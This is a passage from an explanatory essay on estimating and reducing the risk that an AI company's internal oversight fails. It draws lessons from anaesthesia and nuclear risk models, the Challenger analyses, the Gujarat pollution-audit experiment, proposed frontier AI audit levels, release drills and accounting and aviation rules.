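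The researchers had statistics for the two ends of the model and expert opinion for the middle. They took the frequency of the starting events mostly from an Australian collection of voluntary reports. The experts believed that anaesthetists reported only about a tenth of most kinds of incident, so the researchers scaled the figures up. There were no statistics on how fast an accident unfolds, so they used the experts' estimates and adjusted them until the total matched known accident rates. Matching the total is a useful but weak check, because many different sets of estimates could produce the same total.

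The result for supervision is less certain than the others because it depends heavily on a judgment that unsupervised trainees were ten times as likely as the average anaesthetist to put the breathing tube into the wrong passage. Other experts thought this was too high. In her talk *Dynamic Model of Accidents* (Stanford eCorner, 2010), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell said British colleagues had found another of the study's results, a 16 percent reduction from simulator training, a bit optimistic. She said her best experts were the operating room nurses, who "knew exactly how people are messing up." An AI company might likewise learn more from the engineers who prepare its releases than from the executives who approve them.

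Two differences limit what such a company can borrow from the anaesthesia study. The study did not examine the pressure that hospitals put on capable anaesthetists to work faster, which is the nearest equivalent to a launch deadline. Its total could also be checked against a known accident rate, and no such rate is known for catastrophes caused by AI.

### Shared causes in nuclear plants

In 1999, all four emergency diesel generators at a nuclear unit were briefly unavailable while the unit was at full power, because a switch on each was in the wrong position. *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (Ghosh and Apostolakis, 2005) gives this as an example of how one faulty work practice can disable several backups. Engineers usually account for shared failures of identical machines, but they are less likely to account for an organization's habits causing different kinds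 of equipment to fail together.

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident by listing *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause it. For example, if a pump and its backup each fail one time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But if the same rushed crew maintains both, the backup might fail one time in ten when the pump has already failed, and both would then fail one time in 1,000. Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis (1994) developed a correction for this kind of dependence in *The work process analysis model (WPAM)*.

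Ghosh and Apostolakis describe how the method makes this correction for a real plant:

1. For each failure in a cut set, the analyst records the work process it came from, the type of failure, the group of staff involved, and the component.
2. The analyst scores how much each pair of failures has in common. Two failures from the same work process score 1 on that point, and two from different processes score 0. Scores for the type of failure run from 0.01 to 1.
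3. Experts judge how much each organizational factor, such as communication or technical knowledge, matters for each type of failure.
4. The analyst uses the scores and the experts' weights to recalculate the chance of each combination.

In a case study, this roughly doubled the estimated frequency of reactor core damage. The estimates were preliminary and many of the scores were judgments, so the study shows that the organization's effect could be large, but not how large it is.

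An AI company could use the first two steps without the rest. For each check on a release, it could record who set the deadline, who ran the tests, who pays the staff and which summary they read. Two checks with the same answers should not count as independent, whatever the exact score.

Ghosh and Apostolakis also review a simpler method, the omega factor, which splits a component's failure rate into a part inherent in the equipment and a part due to the organization. Organizational factors such as weak procedures or training accounted for 75 percent of the failures in ten years of reports on one type of safety pump at several plants.

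Carrying that percentage over to AI would be a mistake. National Academies Press' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* criticizes a study of oil tankers for assuming that human error causes 80 percent of the risk and technical failure 20 percent. Analysts who investigate far enough can trace almost any failure to somebody's decision, and the true share of risk from human error varies by system and type of accident. Analysts who use a fixed share can also count the same mistake twice, once as a human error and again as the technical failure it caused.

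### When the stated risk is very small

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the commission on *Challenger*, Richard Feynman reports that working engineers put the risk of losing a space shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. For a failure of the main engines, NASA's engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300, and their managers estimated 1 in 100,000.

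Feynman compared the managers' optimism with the record of earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs and that great care might bring the figure a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

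In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA later used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the early risk. According to collectSPACE, it was 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with *Challenger*. This suggests that even the engineers were too optimistic. The new figures may be somewhat pessimistic, though, because they imply only about a 7 percent chance of completing the first 24 flights safely, as NASA did. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which is far closer to the engineers' estimate than to the managers'.

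An AI company can ask its testers and executives to estimate risk separately, before either group sees the other's estimate. Although the testers may be wrong, a large gap is a reason to raise the estimated chance that oversight fails, because the executives' view usually determines whether a model is released.

A very small risk estimate can be wrong even if nobody is under pressure. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that when a report gives a probability of disaster, that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. The paper uses the same formula, with a sound or flawed argument in place of working or failed oversight. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand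 times the stated figure.

One chance in 1,000 is a mild assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers that estimated journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also examined a safety analysis for a particle collider in New York State, which put the chance of one kind of disaster at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3 percent.

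The collider had run for five years before two other researchers noticed a flaw in the argument. Such a flaw means that the original figure deserved less confidence than its size suggested, but not that the danger is greater, and their corrected estimate was lower than the original. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) extends this reasoning to the courts, using the example of a physicist who described the chance of a black-hole disaster at a later collider as less than one in 10⁴⁰.

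Ord and colleagues answer several objections:

- *Uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it.* They agree for ordinary estimates. But when the stated figure is close to zero, almost any other figure is higher.
- *The argument would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil.* They reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out.
- *Their own argument could be wrong.* Even with a 90 percent chance that it is, they calculate, a reader should still raise one in a billion to about one in ten million.

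The correction hardly matters for a stated risk of 10 percent, but it does matter when an AI company calls a model's risk negligible, because the company may have used outdated tests or overlooked a way to misuse the model. Such errors are a separate problem from failed oversight, since a review group could do its job perfectly and still approve a dangerous model because everyone in the field misunderstood what the tests measured.

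### Whether culture fits into a calculation

Nancy Leveson rejects this way of treating organizations. In their 2005 report on NASA's safety culture, Leveson and colleagues named Paté-Cornell and Apostolakis among the few who had tried to include management in probability calculations. They argued that these attempts rest on chains of events in which each event directly causes the next. Such chains cannot represent feedback, like the cycle of safe launches and safety cuts before *Columbia*. Leveson and colleagues also thought that reducing everything to probabilities works badly for human decisions and social behaviour. In *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (2005), a thesis Leveson supervised, Marais proposes instead to monitor risk throughout a system's life, with staff at every level taking part.

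Supporters of quantification concede much of this. Ghosh and Apostolakis write that organizations change constantly and often relax as the memory of the last incident fades, so a calculation that fits a plant today may soon be out of date. They found no consensus on how to include organizational factors and thought it unclear whether it could be done successfully. Pence and Mohaghegh (2020), in *A Discourse on the Incorporation of Organizational Factors into Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, still identify four open questions in a debate that began in the 1980s.

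Their best reply is that leaving out the chance of failure amounts to setting it to zero. In the first example, a company that reports a risk of 0.1 percent has assumed that its oversight never fails, an assumption few people would defend. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with *Challenger*, adds that decision-makers often have to rely on imprecise and disputed expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice.

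This reply is more convincing for AI than for nuclear power. Nuclear engineers take many of their failure rates from operating records, which already include failures caused by poor maintenance, so the rates capture part of the organization's effect on risk even when no one models it. AI developers base their estimates mainly on tests of the model and its safeguards, which don't measure the chance that an executive will ignore the results.

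Leveson's objection still applies to anyone who treats the result as a fixed property of the company, because oversight can decline, as it did in some runs of the NASA simulation. In the first example, if the chance of failure gradually rose from 2 to 10 percent, the true risk would triple while the published figure stayed the same. An executive who dislikes a single total of 0.6 percent may also be tempted to argue for a lower chance of failure until the total looks acceptable. The calculation is more trustworthy for comparing possible improvements than for declaring a model safe.

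### What a company could measure

Some of the inputs leave traces in a company's records, and others will remain guesses for a long time.

| Input | What the company could measure | What it would still have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss a serious problem | The share of planted errors they find | Whether real problems are as easy to spot |
| Executives ignore a warning | What followed each past warning | How they would treat a warning about their most valuable model |
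| One pressure disables every check | How often the launch date came before the test results, and which checks share a boss or budget | How often such pressure changes people's judgment |
| Harm if oversight works | How often testers get past the safeguards | How many people would try to misuse the model, and what damage they would do |
| Harm if oversight fails | What the model can do with its safeguards off | The same, plus how quickly the company could withdraw the model |

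For the guesses, Paté-Cornell recommends asking several experts, and only about matters they have real experience with. She also accepts data from similar systems, as when the designers of the first nuclear power plants relied on experience with submarine reactors. An AI company could use data on how often reviewers in other industries miss planted errors, though it should widen the range of its estimate to allow for differences between the industries.

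### Using ranges

A range shows readers how much of an estimate is guesswork. The next table starts from the earlier example's total of 0.2 percent and changes one input at a time. Its ranges are invented too.

| Input | Range | Total risk at each end |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that oversight fails | 1% to 20% | 0.15% to 1.1% |
| Chance of harm if it fails | 1% to 10% | 0.12% to 0.3% |
| Chance of harm if it works | 0.05% to 0.2% | 0.15% to 0.3% |

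The company should investigate the chance of failed oversight first, because uncertainty about it affects the total most. The total ranges from 0.06 percent with all three inputs at their lowest to 2.2 percent with all three at their highest. Both extremes are unlikely unless the inputs tend to rise and fall together. The National Academies Press appendix recommends giving each uncertain input a spread of possible values, carrying these through the calculation, and showing the result at several levels of confidence. A spreadsheet can do this by repeating the calculation thousands of times with randomly picked values.

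Working backwards from the risk the company is willing to accept is often easier. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider, asking how unlikely a flawed argument and a resulting disaster would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If the AI company's limit is 0.5 percent and the other two inputs keep their original values, oversight must fail less than about 8 percent of the time. People may be able to judge whether the failure rate is below 8 percent even if they can't tell whether it is 2 or 4 percent.

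Past releases alone will seldom show how often oversight fails. If it failed 14 percent of the time, a company would still have about one chance in 20 of seeing no failures in 20 releases. To rule out a rate of 8 percent with the same confidence, the company would need 36 releases in a row without a failure, and its staff and models could change a great deal in that time. Planting errors in test reports produces results much sooner, but it tests only the reviewers, not whether an executive would delay a valuable launch because of what they found.

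## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

A company has to match each safeguard to the failure it should prevent. Requiring extra signatures, for example, does little when every signer is under the same pressure. The company also has to know how each safeguard is likely to go wrong. The table gives a rough judgment of how much seven common safeguards help when they work properly.

| Safeguard | Against capture | Against checkbox compliance | Against incentive pressure |
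|---|---|---|---|
| Safety officer outside the product chain | Some | Little | Strong |
| Internal audit | Little | Strong | Little |
| Board oversight | Some | Little | Some |
| Outside audit | Strong, if the company does not choose and pay the auditor | Strong, if auditors see the work as well as the records | Some |
| Protected reporting by staff | Some | Strong | Some |
| No release while a step is missing | Little | Little | Strong |
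| Notice before a framework changes | Some | Little | Strong |

### How each safeguard fails

A safety officer outside the product chain does not report to the people who build and sell the model, and earns nothing extra from a launch. Barkett and colleagues argue that safety staff also need the authority to halt a release, and that managers under pressure to ship should not be able to overrule them. This safeguard usually fails because the officer has the title but not that authority, as at NASA before the *Columbia* accident. One sign is that the officer learns of launch dates from the announcement. Another, which comes from the NASA simulation, is that able engineers stop applying to join the safety team. An officer can also come to share the product team's view after years of working with it. The officer's objections then get milder while the models get more dangerous, and the change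 is noticeable only to someone who reads several years of objections together.

Internal auditors are the main defence against checkbox compliance, because they can check for themselves whether a test took place. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that these auditors have some independence from product teams, but consider it too little to reassure outsiders. Internal audit fails when auditors check the paperwork instead of the work itself. Their reports then list procedures and dates but no test results, and the same findings recur year after year.

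Directors can overrule the chief executive, and a single launch date usually matters less to them than to the people running the company. But they may want the revenue too, and they often depend on the chief executive for information. The minutes of a failing board may record many briefings but no request for a document that management had not offered. Directors can reduce their dependence on the chief executive by meeting the safety officer and the auditors without executives present.

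If nothing can ship until every step is complete, anyone who wants to launch has to finish the steps or openly ask for a waiver. Companies get around such a rule by deciding that it does not apply, as xAI did with its coding model. The rule can also increase checkbox compliance, because staff may mark a step complete just to unlock the release. A rising share of releases that the company calls minor updates is a sign of the first problem, and several steps marked complete within minutes of one another on launch day are a sign of the second.

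Employees often know which checks are real, because they fill in the forms. Protection from retaliation makes it safer for them to speak but does not ensure that anyone listens. In the three disasters that Barkett and colleagues studied, people raised concerns through the proper channels, and managers followed procedure in overruling them. Barkett and colleagues therefore want companies to record each safety objection, answer it in writing, and pass it to someone outside the chain of command that wants the launch. A failed reporting channel usually gets few reports, but so does one at a company with few problems. Exit interviews help tell the two apart, as does checking how many of the people who used the channel still work there a year later.

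A company could publish changes to its framework 30 days before they take effect. Staff and outsiders would have time to object, and executives would find it harder to rewrite a rule after seeing a model's results. A company can avoid giving notice by "clarifying" a rule instead of amending it, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Clarifications that appear on release day therefore deserve suspicion. One remedy is to judge every model by the wording that applied when its testing began. Changes that only tighten a rule could take effect at once.

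A company with none of these safeguards could begin with the rule against incomplete releases and an officer who can enforce it. Both apply before a model goes on sale, and neither requires cooperation from outside the company. The company would still need auditors and reports from staff to find out whether the rule and the officer were effective.

Outside auditors don't get a launch bonus or report to a boss in the company, but they usually depend on the company for their fee. The best evidence on how much this dependence matters comes from factories in India.

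### Changing who pays the auditor

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, an audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

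Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose about half for the new arrangement and left the rest under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

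- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool. At about $900, it covered the cost of the work and was nearly twice what the other plants reported paying.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
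- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For fine particles from boilers, they reported 93 percent of plants as compliant, but the repeat measurements found 59 percent over the limit. Many of the false figures fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

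The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. But auditors under the new arrangement still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at the plants under the new arrangement. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

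The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in under 10 percent of cases when the plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70 percent when the plant was at more than ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest report. The size of the average fall is less certain than its direction, because a few plants under the old arrangement had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

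The reform's estimated cost was about $1,300 per plant, and its benefit was very tentatively estimated at $7,300. According to 3ie (2019), an organization that supported the study, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking in 2012 but did not introduce them until January 2015.

### What carries over to AI

Certificates, rotation and the threat of punishment did not keep auditors honest while their clients chose and paid them. This is the finding most relevant to AI, because AI companies generally choose their own assessors too. Duflo and colleagues believe that all third-party audit markets share this conflict of interest, but caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

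The experiment cannot show which of the four parts produced the effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, for example, a plant could still secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. A government that copied only the central pool would therefore have little evidence that the pool would work alone.

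Rechecking is also harder for AI because competent auditors can disagree about whether a model is dangerous or a safety committee is independent, whereas two engineers using the same instrument on the same pipe should get similar readings. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an auditor's hacking tests on the same version of the model. It could also compare interview notes, though differences there would be weaker evidence of dishonesty than differences in test results.

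Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms working in each year of the study, but random assignment offers less protection when only a few organizations can do the work and they all know the same few clients. An AI auditor also needs time to understand a company, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when learning about a client is expensive.

The largest difference may be in the consequences of an honest report. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity. An AI company that received a bad report from an auditor might face only embarrassment, so a more honest audit might not make the model any safer.

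### A proposal for auditing AI companies

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors examine a whole company, because an accurate report on one model can still mislead. The company might use a riskier version internally, or engineers might give the model new tools after the audit. Auditors would look at models, computing hardware and governance, and assess the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

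The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors would see | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, an organization chart, some internal information | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
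| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings, safety documents, records of decisions and past incidents, staff from several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, internal messages about safety, major decisions as they happen | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
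| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections by separate teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At the time, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, but thought that heavy investment might make level 3 possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027.

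The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for catching governance failure. At level 1, auditors largely rely on the company's own account of how it makes decisions. At level 2, they compare release checklists and records of decisions with what staff tell them, so they could discover that a committee had read only half the test results before a launch.

Auditors would learn about culture mainly from interviews. If several engineers describe cutting corners in one area, auditors have reason to test the safeguards there more closely. Brundage and colleagues think culture changes slowly enough that a deep assessment once or twice a year is sufficient, with extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents. Managers could bias the findings by choosing who is interviewed, so auditors should choose the interviewees themselves.

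To keep auditors independent, the proposal would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit. It also calls for public disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Payment could never depend on the audit's result, and at level 3 someone other than the company would have to pay. A separate body would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modeled on the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the Enron accounting scandal.

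Under the proposal, an auditor should draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without an adequate reason. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions changed.

Several of the proposal's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, so their employers could gain from more auditing. These contributors also know better than most people what access an evaluator needs. The proposal recommends that an outside body inspect auditors, which would restrict organizations like theirs.

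The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve. Few people understand both advanced AI and auditing, and many AI experts own shares in the companies they would check. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, accrediting auditors by specialty, and letting recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead. They also warn that auditors might refuse to examine the riskiest systems because a lawsuit could cost far more than the fee.

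The shortage also makes capture more likely. In other industries, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of their fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same fees would need at least seven of them to stay below 15 percent, and there are barely that many leading AI companies. Brundage and colleagues concede that the limit may have to be higher for AI, although an auditor could also take on other kinds of client.

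### What AI companies accept in late 2026

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the same access to a model as an ordinary customer. Companies negotiated the terms of deeper access privately and could influence what evaluators published.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a White House agreement called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It covers independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In early December, the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027,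 each company is to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls, and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These promises are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no set date by which to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for the lightest kind of audit. It would also hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did.

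Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from formal accreditation, but the question is a good one. Gujarat addressed it by having somebody else repeat a random sample of the auditors' work.

Individual companies have also made their own arrangements. OpenAI has assessors who work inside the company, with limits on whom they may talk to. Anthropic has a yearly outside review that covers only procedure. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will produce meaningful oversight.

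An industry body could eventually take over some of this work. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, describes talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an organization that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Such a body could collect fees from every company and assign the auditors, which would reproduce the central pool used in Gujarat. But if the companies controlled its budget and appointments, they could run the pool in their own interest.

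### Rehearsing a hold on a profitable release

A company can test whether anyone is able to stop a launch by actually delaying one. At Tarnbrook, the fictional AI company, the board could agree in advance to accept the cost of delaying one profitable release by 48 hours during the year. The safety officer would choose the release and order the delay without telling anyone else that it was a drill.

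An observer would then record three things:

- how long it takes before nobody, including employees and business partners, can use the model
- who tries to get the hold lifted, and whether they offer evidence or only mention the launch date
- whether the chief executive supports the officer before knowing that the hold is a test.

Staff should know that drills happen, but not when, just as Gujarat's auditors knew that someone might repeat their readings. If everyone knows that a particular hold is a drill, it tests whether the company can switch the model off, but not whether anyone will defend the decision when money is at stake.

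Barkett and colleagues recommend a related exercise called a premortem. Before a release, staff imagine that it has gone badly wrong and write down the chain of decisions that could have led there. A premortem takes a few hours and produces realistic scenarios for drills.

### Planting a flawed evaluation

Tarnbrook could plant an error in the report for a model that is about to launch, instead of in an old report. Suppose the model's real hacking score is above the company's danger threshold. Someone outside the review group changes one figure in the reviewers' copy so that the score appears to be below the threshold.

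If the reviewers find the error, the corrected score should delay the launch until the required safeguards are in place, so the test also shows whether the chief executive accepts bad news from them. If the reviewers miss the error, the organizer reveals it before anyone makes the final decision.

Without strict precautions, this test could cause the accident it is supposed to prevent. A director should hold a sealed copy of the true results, and the launch should be impossible until that director has confirmed that everyone has the correct version.

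The planted errors should vary in difficulty, because most reviewers will notice a missing page, but fewer will notice that the testers used last month's version of the model or left out tools that customers will have. A test with only a few errors also gives a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch them. If they catch seven of ten, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. Ten errors can therefore reveal a very bad review process, but they are too few to show whether a decent one has improved since last year.

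Reviewers may resent being tested with planted flaws. They may also start looking for wrong figures and neglect larger questions, such as whether the company ran the right evaluation, so some of the planted flaws should be bad arguments or missing evaluations.

### Following up old objections

A reviewer who doesn't report to the chief executive could collect every written safety objection from the past two years. For each, the reviewer would note the reply, how long it took, what the company did, and what happened afterwards.

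Many objections are mistaken, so a high rejection rate does not by itself show a problem. The reviewer can learn more from the replies. A useful reply addresses the objection, as in "We repeated the test with the missing tools and the score did not change," rather than just acknowledging it with "we have noted your concern." The reviewer should also check what happened to the people who objected. If they left or lost influence more often than similar colleagues, others will have noticed and may be less willing to object.

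Later events don't reliably show who was right, because a risky release can go well through luck and nobody can observe the harm that a cancelled one would have done. The reviewer should judge each reply by the evidence available at the time. It also helps to ask former employees about objections they never wrote down.

### What these safeguards cost

The auditor's fee is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but delay can be expensive. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so an audit lasting several months could end after the model it covers is out of date. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues would limit the delay by assessing governance on a fixed schedule, reviewing major changes as they happen,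 and automatically monitoring a model's everyday behaviour. A slow audit of how a company makes decisions can stay useful through several releases if the company doesn't change that process.

Giving auditors deeper access increases the danger of leaks. An auditor might see a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, and dividing sensitive material among several people. They also want secure testing environments in which the auditor cannot take the model and the company cannot watch the tests. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

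Independent reviewers can also lack expertise, as the 737 MAX case suggests, but insiders have blind spots too. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that companies' internal testers are mostly adults with technical training, who look for failures they can imagine. A security researcher may recognize a manipulative message that a child would take for friendly conversation, so a review team may need a child psychologist as well as a hacking expert. It may also need one person to take responsibility for the whole report, since Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings.

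Safety staff who sit apart from the product team may hear about problems too late, and engineers may start treating them as police. NASA's trusted agents had the opposite problem of being too close to the projects. A reasonable compromise is to let safety staff attend product meetings and see test results as they arrive, while someone outside the product chain decides their pay and promotion. The company can check whether this works by recording when safety staff first hear of each new model. If that happens after the company has set a launch date, they have little chance to influence anything besides the date.

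## Deciding whether a standard should require it

A company can adopt all of these safeguards voluntarily, but a company racing a competitor to release a model is the least likely to do so, which is the main reason to consider requiring them. Rule-makers in accounting, nuclear power and aviation have faced the same choice. After scandals or disasters, they wrote rules or advice on the assumption that the people in charge of the checks can fail.

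### Rules that already assume overseers can fail

Auditors in many countries follow standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its fraud standard, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. It covers management override, in which executives use their authority to get around controls that work on everyone else. For example, a finance director might tell a clerk to record next month's sales this month. Auditors must treat override as a fraud risk "irrespective of the auditor's assessment" of how likely it is, because "the risk is nevertheless present in all entities."

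Auditors can never set aside the risk that managers will override controls, so an auditor who has known the finance director for ten years and trusts her completely must run the same checks as one who has just met her. The auditor tests entries in the accounts, including some from the end of the period, reviews earlier estimates for signs of bias, and asks about the business reason for any large, unusual transaction. Auditors must also presume a risk of fraud in how a company records revenue, but they can sometimes set that presumption aside, for instance for a landlord with one property and one tenant.

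The auditor then looks harder wherever executives have a motive to misreport. If their bonuses depend on profit, the auditor might search for missing expenses. An AI auditor who found bonuses tied to a launch date could search for missing tests.

American rules on financial controls go further, because they let an auditor report weak oversight as a defect in its own right. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of public companies to assess their financial controls every year, and many companies must also have their auditor examine them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines a *material weakness* as a deficiency that leaves a "reasonable possibility" that the controls will miss a significant error in the accounts. Managers must disclose any material weakness they identify, and they may not call their controls effective while one exists.

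*AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for the auditor's examination, lists four indicators of a material weakness. One is ineffective oversight by the audit committee, the directors who supervise the accounts. A weakness can be material even if the accounts contain no error, because its severity depends on whether the controls could miss one. The auditor need not put a percentage on that chance. Under a similar rule for AI, a safety committee that had read only half the test results would be a reportable weakness even if the model turned out to be harmless. One awkward feature of the arrangement is that the audit committee also hires the auditor who judges it.

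After Fukushima, a group of senior advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took up the same problem in a 2017 report, *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (INSAG-27). They point out that Japan had the accident despite an advanced nuclear industry, an experienced regulator and international reviews, including one of its regulatory system in 2007. They therefore apply the reactor design principle of independent layers to institutions. One participant's inattention should never be enough to defeat the system, and no "common mode failure" should affect all of its parts. Their examples of such failures in an organization are "inappropriate leadership and groupthink."

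INSAG-27 calls for three strong and separate groups: the industry, the regulator, and the workers, public and politicians who hold both to account. Inside an operating company, safety oversight should sit outside the chain of command that runs the plant. The regulator needs similar layers of oversight within its own organization, and parliament should check that the regulator has the skill and resources to do its job. INSAG-27 is only advice, but it asks the IAEA to turn that advice into formal guidelines.

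After the 737 MAX crashes, the US Congress addressed a narrower problem, pressure on the manufacturers' employees who certify aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Since December 2020, the U.S. Code has prohibited supervisors at makers of large aircraft from interfering with these certifiers, and supervisors who do so personally face a fine. Interference includes threats, harassment, and giving certifiers other duties that conflict with their certification work. Certifiers must report interference to an office within the company, which investigates and passes the report to the FAA. The FAA must also "continuously seek to eliminate or minimize interference".

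Congress also had to undo some pressure it had created. A 2018 law had told the FAA to streamline certification and reduce delays, partly by making full use of delegation (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The 2020 law repealed those provisions.

Pressure on certifiers has continued since the law passed. Several months before its passage, the FAA (2020) had proposed penalties against Boeing, alleging that managers put undue pressure on certifiers in South Carolina. The FAA (2025) then found that, between September 2023 and February 2024, a Boeing employee pressed a certifier to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the certifier had determined that the aircraft did not meet the applicable standards. The FAA did not explain in its announcement how it found out, so the case does not show whether the reporting duty works.

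### Costs and effects of the material-weakness rules

Of these four models, the material-weakness rules have the most research behind them. Some companies are exempt from the auditor's examination, and the US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) compares them with companies that are not.

When a company lost its exemption, its audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, that year and then mostly levelled off. Large companies spend more in total, but the cost is a heavier burden for small ones. These figures come from a sample of 96 companies that may not be representative. They also leave out staff time and software, which companies rarely record separately.

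The benefits are harder to measure. GAO examined 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts in 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73 percent) reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 (59 percent) of the 44 that had to have the auditor's examination. This fits the idea that an outside examination improves controls, but a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven even if the two groups were alike. Exempt companies also tend to be smaller, which could explain the difference. Because all 100 companies had already made serious errors, the comparison cannot measure how many errors the examination prevents. GAO found in 2013 that exempt companies corrected their accounts more often, but size could explain that too.

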